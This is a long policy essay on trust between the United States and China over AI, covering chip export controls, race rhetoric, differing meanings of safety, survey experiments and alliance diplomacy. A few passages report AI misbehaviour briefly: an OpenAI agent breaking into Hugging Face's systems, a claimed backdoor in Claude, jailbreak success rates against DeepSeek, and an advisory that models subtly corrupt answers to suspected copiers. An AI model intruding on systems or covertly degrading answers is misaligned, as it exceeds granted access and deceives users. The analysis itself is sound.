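The American complaint about military research is older than the one about distillation. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and its defence industry. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in weapons. It cited China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use advanced chips for purposes such as designing nuclear weapons and missiles. The complaint is about intentions,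 but much of it comes from the difficulty of telling peaceful equipment from threatening equipment, which Jervis described.

Chinese officials reply in general terms that the United States stretches the idea of national security too far. They could add that Washington also combines civilian and military AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, relies on private companies for innovation and calls for the Department of Defense to adopt more AI.

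In cybersecurity, each side suspects the other's products. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and American plans for extra security reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

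Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, lists their spread among the complaints of Beijing's critics. The complaint is mainly that neither the developer nor its government can recall a downloaded model that someone is using to attack computers. But defenders can download the same model. According to Xiao, an open model from Z.AI helped contain an OpenAI agent that got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Z.AI is one of the six companies in the September advisory.

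Americans who doubt that Beijing will keep its commitments often cite a pledge the two governments made in 2015. Each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The word "knowingly" raised the same difficulty that "awareness" now raises over distillation.

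### American chip controls and their reversals

Beijing complains most persistently about the export controls that Joe Biden's government introduced in October 2022. These required companies to get licences to send advanced chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. Officials were to refuse most applications for the chips by default.

Washington has since both tightened and eased its export controls. A law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as growing "in fits and starts". In January 2025 Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments. That November they suspended for one year a separate rule extending controls to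 affiliates of listed companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for some chips.

The bureau tightened controls again on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100 chips and far less than developers use to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,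 Thailand and Brazil. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The timing made matters worse because Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, as Stanciuc noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to introduce new technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

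The United States answers that the rule closes a loophole. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions, and adds that the United States wants to promote its technology abroad for "legitimate commercial purposes". A government that forbids the sale of a chip seems to have little reason to allow its unlimited rental. But the licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese maker of hospital software and a Chinese military contractor would both face it if they rented enough capacity.

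The reversals give Beijing reason to doubt that an American promise will last even within one presidency, since the same president was in office throughout. A Chinese company that made plans after the January easing had less than a year before its rented capacity came under threat. Beijing also cannot easily attribute the November rule to an agency acting alone, because the bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing. However, Morrison Foerster considers the long-term trend towards tighter controls clear. Chinese officials may therefore expect controls to tighten over several years but find policy hard to predict over several months. Neither the expected tightening nor the short-term uncertainty gives them much reason to accept a lasting restraint in exchange for an American concession.

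### How talk of a race makes defence look hostile

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its introduction describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". Just Security notes that China's plan of the same month doesn't name the United States or any other country. But China had announced well before then that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

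Race language affects how a rival interprets an ambiguous act. A government might restrict chips because it fears their military use, or because it wants to stay ahead in everything. If it has already said it wants dominance, the second explanation looks more likely to its rival. In terms of the one-round game, a government that talks only of winning seems to prefer a one-sided lead to mutual restraint, even if it doesn't.

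An example with invented numbers shows how the two signs combine. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to be security-seeking or greedy. It also believes that a security-seeking government would issue a rule like November's with a probability of 60 per cent, and a greedy one with a probability of 90 per cent. After seeing the rule, Beijing should put the chance that Washington is security-seeking at 40 per cent. If a security-seeking government is also half as likely as a greedy one to talk of dominance, whatever rules it issues, hearing such talk should lower the estimate to 25 per cent. But if American politicians of every kind talk this way to please voters, the talk carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 40 per cent. Chinese officials who overlook American domestic politics would then become more suspicious than the evidence justifies.

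American politicians sometimes present a defensive measure as a move in a race. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", and called China "our foremost enemy". A Chinese official who read both this statement and the bureau's announcement would find two American explanations of the same rule, and would have reason to prepare for the worse one.

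Commercial events can also add to the distrust. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's release of R1 intensified talk of an AI "arms race", although R1 was a company's product. Defences against distillation could have a similar effect. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. A Chinese customer who discovered this might well call it sabotage, especially if they had not been copying anything.

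Beijing's suspicion of safety proposals follows from this. In March 2026 Xiao wrote that China sees American talk of security as cover for an intention to contain its development. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see even a proposed pause in AI training as a hidden form of containment. The suspicion has some logic, since a pause would deny the country that is behind its chance to catch up. The American plan does little to dispel it, because the chapter that calls for testing frontier models for security risks also calls for stricter chip controls and for resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies. A country worried about biological weapons would want those tests even if it had no rival, but this argument is weaker for a limit that would leave the United States in the lead.

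Some Americans suspect that China, too, uses the language of safety for other purposes. Kimmel reports the view that Beijing uses talks to delay, and suggests that Xi's call for AI that is "secure and controllable" could mean protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. China also describes its own measures as defensive. On 1 December 2026, its commerce ministry said this of new Chinese laws that American officials had warned businesses about, and called American measures "malicious suppression" (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026).

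### Opinion among negotiators and companies

Former officials who have negotiated with China tend to expect little from new talks. Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people who had taken part in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts) or AI safety work. They rated twelve possible subjects for AI talks from 1 to 5, both for value in reducing serious risks and for feasibility, which Kimmel defined as the chance that a government dialogue "can lead to meaningful progress on this topic".

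Both groups mostly thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials rated only two of the twelve subjects as more likely than not to produce progress. The second group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. Kimmel recruited the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the poll covers a small circle and doesn't represent public opinion in either country. The difference between the groups is still informative because the former officials had seen governments suspend or ignore earlier arrangements.

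In its December statement, the Chinese commerce ministry cited a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which 95 per cent of American companies considered their Chinese operations important to their global competitiveness and 92 per cent reported that those operations were profitable. Xinhua's report gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. A company can make money in a country whose government it doesn't trust, so these figures are evidence of shared interest rather than trust.

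### Whether export controls answer distrust or cause it

Export controls may be a reasonable response to distrust, a cause of it, or both. American distrust of Chinese computing is at least seven years older than the main controls, so those controls cannot have started it. Four of the 28 Chinese organisations that the October 2022 rule singled out had been on the Entity List since 2015, because American officials believed that China was using their supercomputers in nuclear weapons work.

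The controls may still have deepened distrust on both sides. Xiao recalls that Chinese and American AI researchers met regularly at conferences for much of the past decade, and blames the later decline on Washington's decision to treat AI as a matter of national security. But AI also became far more useful to armies in those years, which could have frightened both governments even without the controls. Comparing what Chinese officials told each other about American intentions shortly before and after October 2022 would help separate the two explanations. Their public statements are less useful, because a government gains by complaining about restrictions whether or not they have changed its beliefs.

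Some of Washington's evidence of Chinese bad faith is partly a result of its own policy. No one would smuggle chips that anyone could buy legally. The September advisory also claims that DeepSeek used distillation to save on computing and research costs, and export controls make computing power harder for Chinese companies to get. This doesn't excuse fraud, but a rise in smuggling after a stricter rule is poor evidence that Beijing has become more hostile.

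The easing of controls in January 2026 offers a partial test of whether they cause distrust. If they do, relaxing them should reduce it, and in May the two leaders did agree to start an official dialogue on AI. But the American suspension of the rule on affiliates was also in force, and the leaders had other business to settle, so the easing may not be the only reason for the dialogue. In June *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was still complaining about limits on investment, chips and cloud computing in *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026). Records of end-use inspections would be better evidence than the dialogue or the article. If Beijing allowed more inspections after January and fewer after November, it would be responding to the controls with actions and not only statements.

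Washington's choice of targets is evidence about its motives. A government that mainly feared military use would exempt buyers who could prove that their work was civilian. The bureau did something like this in October 2022, when it removed nine organisations from the Unverified List for meeting its requirements, although it added 31 others. The November 2026 rule is harder to explain by military fears, because it requires a licence for Chinese customers whatever they use the chips for. On balance, the controls look like a response to real military fears, extended far enough to deepen Chinese suspicion of containment.

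Washington's response to an offer of inspection would be the best evidence of why it maintains its controls. Suppose Beijing offered American inspectors permanent access to every Chinese data centre that used American chips, and the inspections were reliable. If Washington then relaxed its controls, distrust of military use would have been the main reason for them. If it refused, the more likely reason would be a wish to stay ahead, which Chinese reassurance could not remove. At present, such an offer would prove little, because even an American government that wanted to relax the controls could cite the replica servers as a reason to refuse.

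## How differences in values and political systems affect trust

Differences in values can damage trust by creating confusion about what terms mean. Reliable inspection could show American officials what a Chinese data centre was training, but not what a Chinese regulator meant by calling the model safe. The regulator might mean that it would not help anyone build a weapon, or that it would not criticise the Communist Party. Differences in values can also damage trust because governments judge a foreign state by how it treats its own people, or because each side fears what the other would do with a decisive lead. Agreeing on definitions might clear up the confusion, but it would do little to reduce this fear.

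### What each side means by safety

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and regulators first applied it to AI mainly to mean control of information. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that the early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting existing controls on information. Sheehan adds that many parts of China's approach directly conflict with American values on free speech and on the state's power over private companies.

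A model can satisfy such rules and still be easy to misuse. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay carried by QOSHE, cites American government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. Standard methods of bypassing safeguards produced harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The essay attributes China's weaker safeguards partly to its focus on political content, but a developer that spent less on safeguards would get similar results.

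Chinese officials have since widened what they mean by safety. Version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers the risk that a model could help terrorists make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also describes a future AI that copies itself, acquires resources and competes with people for control. In a commentary cited by China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. In official Chinese usage, "social stability" includes the absence of political unrest, so the framework adds catastrophic risks to the older concern with political control.

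Chinese institutions differ in how seriously they take the new risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*.

The American government's language has moved in the other direction. In 2023 Biden signed an executive order that called for tests of whether models could help people make weapons or attack computers. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the vice-president, JD Vance, soon dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". That June the commerce department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the China Focus student prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground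 for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li interprets this as a shift from "safety", which implies a shared danger, to "security", which implies an advantage over others. The contrast is overstated, since the American plan of July 2025 still calls for testing frontier models for security risks. But the shift shows that the gap between the two governments' vocabularies can change within a couple of years while their political systems stay the same.

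European officials more often speak of "trustworthy AI", and the EU's AI Act covers threats to fundamental rights, such as biased hiring software, as well as physical dangers. In a 2025 essay published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Dong Ting, a fellow there, suspects that each vocabulary serves a strategy. Dong argues that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling the danger, and that Europe's language extends its expertise in regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good" and says that a few countries should not monopolise its governance.

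In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and method of governance. Among the risks, they judged the overlap strong on reliability and on transparency to users, moderate on bias, explainability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy. They found less agreement on methods, with weak overlap on liability, risk assessments and disclosure of information.

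The evidence suggests that the two countries see many of the same dangers but disagree more about what to do. But it is already dated, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump revoked. Two of the researchers also based the ratings on discussion, with no formal measure of how consistently the team had sorted the passages.

Even where the documents overlap, testers may be looking for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but listed this alongside gambling and pornography in a category then called "content security". Biden's order focused on how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A model that refused every forbidden question might pass the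 Chinese test but fail the American one if its answers to innocent-looking questions together explained how to make a weapon.

### What the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary reveals

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), participants realised early on that they couldn't understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions. Each team therefore wrote its own list of definitions, and they published the first ones in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 more terms, all related to AI risk, and each side defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). None of the definitions is official.

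The paired entries help distinguish differences in wording from real disagreements. If two people disagree about a term, they can replace it with each side's definition and see whether they still disagree.

The difference between American and Chinese definitions of "loss of control" is mostly one of wording. The American definition in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese entry, which the military lawyer Li Qiang wrote for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is broader. It also covers systems that fail to operate as people intended, so a warehouse robot that misunderstands an instruction might count even if a worker can switch it off. It includes terrorists learning from a model how to make weapons, which Americans would normally call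 misuse.

The two governments' different uses of the term "loss of control" could matter in an emergency. If Beijing used the incident channel to warn of a "loss of control", American officials might search for a runaway AI when the real danger was a terrorist group with instructions for making a weapon. But neither government wants either event, so the dispute disappears once each knows what the other means.

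The definitions of "transparency" are harder to reconcile. The American entry defines it as the extent to which information about an AI system is available to individuals, including people who may not know they are dealing with one. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts also want people to understand how a system works and what data it uses, but add that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". Suppose police software wrongly labels someone a political risk. Hiding this from the person would make the system less transparent under the American definition, whereas the authorities could keep it secret in the national interest and still call the system transparent under the Chinese one.

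The United States and China disagree about what the state owes the individual. But agencies in both countries keep secrets, and neither government would share information with the other if doing so harmed its own national interests. The disagreement therefore affects citizens more than it affects dealings between the two governments.

Allies also need shared definitions, so the need isn't itself a sign of hostile values. The European Commission and NIST, the American standards agency, received 34 contributions from the public when they revised their list, the *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. But that joint list comes from governments, while the Chinese and American experts wrote theirs in parallel and without official authority.

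### Judging a government by its domestic conduct

A government that censors its citizens and imprisons its critics might seem untrustworthy to American officials for two reasons. First, rulers who mistreat their own people may have few scruples about deceiving foreigners. Second, courts, legislatures and newspapers have much less freedom in China than in democracies to expose a government that breaks an agreement. Some theorists think domestic reforms can reassure a rival.

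In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) tested whether voters treat foreign countries differently according to their political systems. They told American and British respondents about an unnamed country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the country was a democracy, and the others that it was not. When it was a democracy, support for a military strike was lower by about 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States. Respondents also saw a democracy as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it.

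Because the description was chosen at random, it caused the difference, but the word "democracy" may convey more than a system of government. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that the word also changes people's beliefs about where a country is. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argued that Americans assume a democracy is mostly white, and that this assumption largely explains their reluctance to attack it.

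*Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks, 2025) reanalysed the data behind that argument. Calling the country a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the story did not mention race and by 0.25 points when it did, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In a larger second survey, the effect of democracy seemed to weaken when the story described the country as nonwhite, but the change fell just short of statistical significance. Race may therefore account for some of the effect, but the data do not support the claim that it accounts for most of it.

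Researchers have repeated the experiment with Chinese respondents and reached conflicting results. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports that the Chinese public is as reluctant to use force against democracies as Western publics are. But Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2020) surveyed people in Brazil and China for *How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace?* and found that Chinese respondents did not seem to distinguish between democracies and other states once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the attack. If the first result is right, solidarity between democracies can't fully explain the reluctance, and people who live under one-party rule may also expect a democracy to be less dangerous.

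None of these experiments named China as the country to be attacked. Some respondents may have had a real country in mind anyway. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* found that about 20 per cent of respondents did so in a study covering Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, despite being encouraged not to. The respondents in these experiments were also ordinary people answering questions about bombing another country, which is very different from officials deciding whether to believe a promise about AI. The experiments make it plausible that regime type affects trust, but they do not measure how much it would affect an AI agreement.

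A modest effect could still decide whether a government accepts a demanding agreement. Suppose an American official would be 95 per cent sure of a democratic partner's sincerity, but only 85 per cent sure of China's because of its political system. That confidence in China would be below the 89 per cent threshold in the earlier example of an AI limit, but far above the one-in-three chance at which a government might act on a warning.

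How reasonable it is to trust China less depends on the reason. Repression at home is weak evidence that a government will break agreements abroad, because it can silence a critic with little risk, while a rival state can retaliate. The lack of a free press is a stronger reason for distrust, since it makes a breach easier to hide. But inspectors could make breaches easier to detect without any change in China's political system. Elections also make democracies' commitments uncertain. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after an election replaced the president who had agreed to it.

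### What each side fears the other would do with superior AI

In the one-round game, conflicting values can raise k, the loss a government suffers if it holds back while its rival races, even if they don't change its estimate of the rival's intentions. Losing a race is worse when the winner might use its lead to impose a way of life that the loser rejects.

Western governments fear that China could use superior AI for surveillance and coercion. Chinese police already use facial recognition and data analysis to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Better AI could make such monitoring cheaper and more thorough, and the Chinese government might offer the technology to other authoritarian rulers. Military superiority could also help China coerce its neighbours, above all Taiwan, which it claims as its territory.

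Chinese writers more often fear American domination. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "the impact of America's AI armament on strategic stability between China and the United States"), argue that Washington is bringing AI into its conventional and nuclear forces to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They think this could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike and set off an arms race. They recommend that China strengthen its own capacity for AI warfare while also promoting global rules and looking for areas of cooperation with the United States.

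Chinese leaders fear American domination because they fear for the Communist Party's survival. A 2013 internal party document, known as Document No. 9, listed the promotion of Western constitutional democracy among the threats to party rule. American forces had overthrown the government of Iraq ten years earlier. A Chinese official who understands the United States well could still worry about what it might do if it no longer had to fear Chinese retaliation.

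These fears raise the amount of trust an agreement requires. Suppose t, the value of racing while the rival holds back, is 0.5. If a government thinks falling behind a fairly friendly country would give k a value of 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.67. If it thinks falling behind a hostile country would raise k to 9, the threshold is about 0.95. The government could then accept a limit with the friendly country and refuse it with the hostile one, even if it considered both equally likely to keep their word.

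It is hard to say how much of the American fear of China's AI comes from differences in values. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in the 1990s that 500 British nuclear weapons worried the United States less than five North Korean ones, so military power alone can't explain fear. But Britain is an ally as well as a democracy, so the difference may not come from values. Shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace, since China and the Soviet Union were both communist when they fought on their border in 1969. If China became a democracy, Americans would probably fear its AI less, but the two countries could still quarrel over Taiwan and military power in Asia.

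### Agreeing on a practice for different reasons

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues believe that people overestimate the conflict of values. They argue that misunderstandings between cultures undermine trust more than fundamental disagreements do. They also argue that countries can cooperate without agreeing about every use of AI, and that people who disagree about principles can sometimes agree on what to do in practice.

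China's social credit system shows how misunderstandings arise. Many Western reports described it as a single score that rated every citizen, but no such national score exists. A foreign official who believed those reports would have had an exaggerated idea of how the Chinese state uses data. But correcting the error would not remove the objection to the surveillance that does take place.

Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the disputes between governments. Chinese officials understand that American chip controls are meant to limit China's access to computing power, and they object for that reason. Cultural confusion did not cause the dispute over distillation either. Better translations may greatly help researchers who rarely meet, but they may do little for officials who have opposed interests and already understand each other.

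The stronger argument is that countries can adopt similar practices without first adopting similar politics. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* gives the example of gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. The Chinese government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that people pass on to their children, and brought many of its ethics rules closer to European and American ones, at least on paper. But gene editing was a favourable case, because Beijing gave up little that it wanted and did not have to worry that a rival would gain a military lead.

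### A weapon under human control

The argument that people with different values can support the same rule holds up fairly well even for human control of weapons, which is a harder case. An American military lawyer might insist on human control so that someone can judge whether an attack is legal. A Chinese party official might insist on it because the armed forces must obey the Party. Engineers in both countries might support it because they know that software makes mistakes. Their governments have also agreed, first on keeping humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons and later in the understanding on military AI they reached in Shenzhen.

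The experts' definitions show how much that rule leaves open. In the American glossary, "meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. They must also be properly trained, and the weapon must be designed and tested for effective control. The Chinese experts, who note that this is not an official military term, say that a person should confirm critical steps, including the one just before a strike. If an operator studied an area and then sent in a drone that chose its own targets, the attack might meet the American definition but not the Chinese one.

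China's position on banning such weapons is much less strict than this suggests. The Chinese glossary cites a government paper that gives five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns and expands its functions in ways that people did not foresee.

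A drone that hunts people on its own would lack one of these features if it had a working off switch. It might not count as "acceptable" either, because acceptable weapons must always remain under human control. The American military's rule is also flexible, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves room to argue about what is appropriate. Both governments have therefore kept much of their freedom to build autonomous weapons. Differences in moral values have little to do with the main obstacles to a stricter agreement, which are that each government wants this freedom and would find it hard to check the other's software.

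### Censorship and surveillance

The United States and China can't work together to improve a safety test when they want opposite results from it. Chinese regulators may treat a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party as a safety failure. *America's AI Action Plan* directs US officials to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Party's talking points. US officials could therefore see a defect in an answer that Chinese regulators consider safe.

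Siddiqui and colleagues found significant overlap between the United States and China on the need to label AI-generated content. A label that tells viewers a machine made a video can help an American voter recognise a fake and help a Chinese censor control rumours. But Chinese draft laws also call for ways to trace content. If a hidden mark identified the person who made the video, it could help the police find a dissident. The two governments might agree on labels that identify AI-generated content but disagree on those that identify its creator, although both are technically similar.

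Agreement is even harder on surveillance, because people can agree on a practice for different reasons only as long as those reasons lead them to the same decisions. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and then treat them badly because of it. European officials would gain nothing from a joint standard that made such a system more accurate, since they object to the scoring itself.

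### Where cooperation needs shared values

Governments can exchange warnings without sharing values, as long as they understand each other's terms. Hospitals in Chicago and Chengdu both need to know if an AI agent is attacking medical computers, whatever their governments think of free speech. Governments can also compare terms and test methods without sharing values. The glossary was useful because the two teams did not try to settle their differences. Each side learned something from the entry on transparency that a vague joint definition would have hidden.

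Joint research and testing require more care in choosing the subject. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends starting with severe dangers that clearly threaten both countries, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. To work together on this, researchers need only agree that such a weapon would be a disaster. The essay also recommends discussing external safeguards such as content filters, because experts can do this without revealing how their models work. These discussions may still carry a political risk, because methods that reliably recognise requests for help with a pathogen could also recognise requests for help with a protest. American researchers might therefore be more comfortable sharing a way to measure the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons than a better filter.

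Limits on AI development or use do not always need shared values. Two hostile governments could agree not to build a system that neither knows how to control, since each would be protecting itself. Their conflict of values would still make the agreement harder to reach, because each would lose more if it alone complied.

Agreeing on a limit to AI requires shared values when the limit concerns how a state may treat people, as it does with AI that can persuade large numbers of people. Siddiqui and colleagues found much more concern about such AI in American documents than in Chinese ones, although China has long regulated algorithms that could mobilise the public. Foreign campaigns to influence elections or stir up unrest might worry both governments enough for them to reach a narrow agreement. A general limit would also have to cover what a government may do to persuade its own citizens, and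 Washington and Beijing share no principle on that.

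## The part played by Western allies

An agreement between Washington and Beijing on frontier AI would have gaps if it bound only those two governments. Google DeepMind is based in London, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If American law stopped a company from training a dangerous model at home, the company might rent a data centre in Canada. Beijing therefore has to consider what the allies would do, and the allies have to decide how far they trust Washington.

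Each extra party whose cooperation is essential makes an agreement more fragile. If a limit required ten governments to keep it, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would keep it would be about 60 per cent. This example exaggerates the problem, because few allies have companies that could train a frontier model, and the rest could do little harm by breaking a limit.

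Allies can also make an agreement easier by vouching for one side to the other. Suppose that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, inspected an American laboratory and told Beijing that it was keeping to an agreed limit. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Beijing was 60 per cent sure of the laboratory's compliance beforehand. Independent inspectors would always clear a compliant laboratory and would miss a breach one time in ten, while inspectors who reported whatever Washington wanted would clear the laboratory in either case. If Beijing were certain that the British inspectors were independent, their report would raise its confidence in the laboratory's compliance to 94 per cent. If it thought there was only an even chance of that, the report would raise its confidence to 73 per cent. To reach the 89 per cent threshold from the earlier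 example of an AI limit, Beijing would have to be about 90 per cent sure that the inspectors were independent.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, had asked him to withdraw the invitation. China, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to tackle the biggest threats from AI.

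The summit also produced what Quartz describes as a deal to vet companies' models before their release. Only governments that Britain considered like-minded took part, which excluded China. British officials could defend the exclusion because joint testing exposes more than a general declaration does. A Chinese official could equally conclude that Britain wanted China to sign the declaration but not to take part in the testing.

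After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up AI safety institutes, which formed an international network in 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. According to the China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, the Chinese network includes two agencies with direct government ties, so Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view. Beijing has similar doubts about Britain.

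In December 2025 the network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Li sees this as part of the same shift as the renaming of the American institute. The change did not make China a member, but the new name may describe work that is easier to share with China. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that the institutes' work had narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). Chinese scientists could contribute to both without accepting Western views on bias or free speech.

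The Western allies split at the Paris summit of February 2025. China, France and blocs such as the EU were among the 61 signatories of a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and contained too little on national security.

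Beijing could take Britain's refusal to sign as evidence that Britain follows Washington. The evidence is weak, because a fully independent Britain with the same complaints would also have refused. France's signature is better evidence that an American ally can take a different position from Washington when it wants to.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is an American-led arrangement to secure the supplies that AI depends on, including minerals, energy and chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on wider access to AI.

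The EU joined Pax Silica later. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said it joined for secure supply chains, coordination among "trusted allies and partners" and new business for European companies. It published this on 25 June, the day of a Pax Silica summit in Washington. At the summit, the American official Jacob Helberg rejected attempts to create a global framework for AI governance, IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also criticised governments that try to control every layer of their own technology, an ambition with many supporters in Europe. The EU had therefore joined an American supply-chain plan without accepting the American view of regulation.

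China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, aims to promote international AI cooperation and global AI governance. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American. In November, when WAICO had 38 founding members, China became the first to approve the agreement, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

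Xi proposed WAICO at a summit in the autumn of 2025, before the first countries signed the Pax Silica declaration. These dates don't support the view, which Xiao attributes to some people in Washington, that the organisation is China's answer to Pax Silica. Beijing may still have recruited members harder because of Pax Silica.

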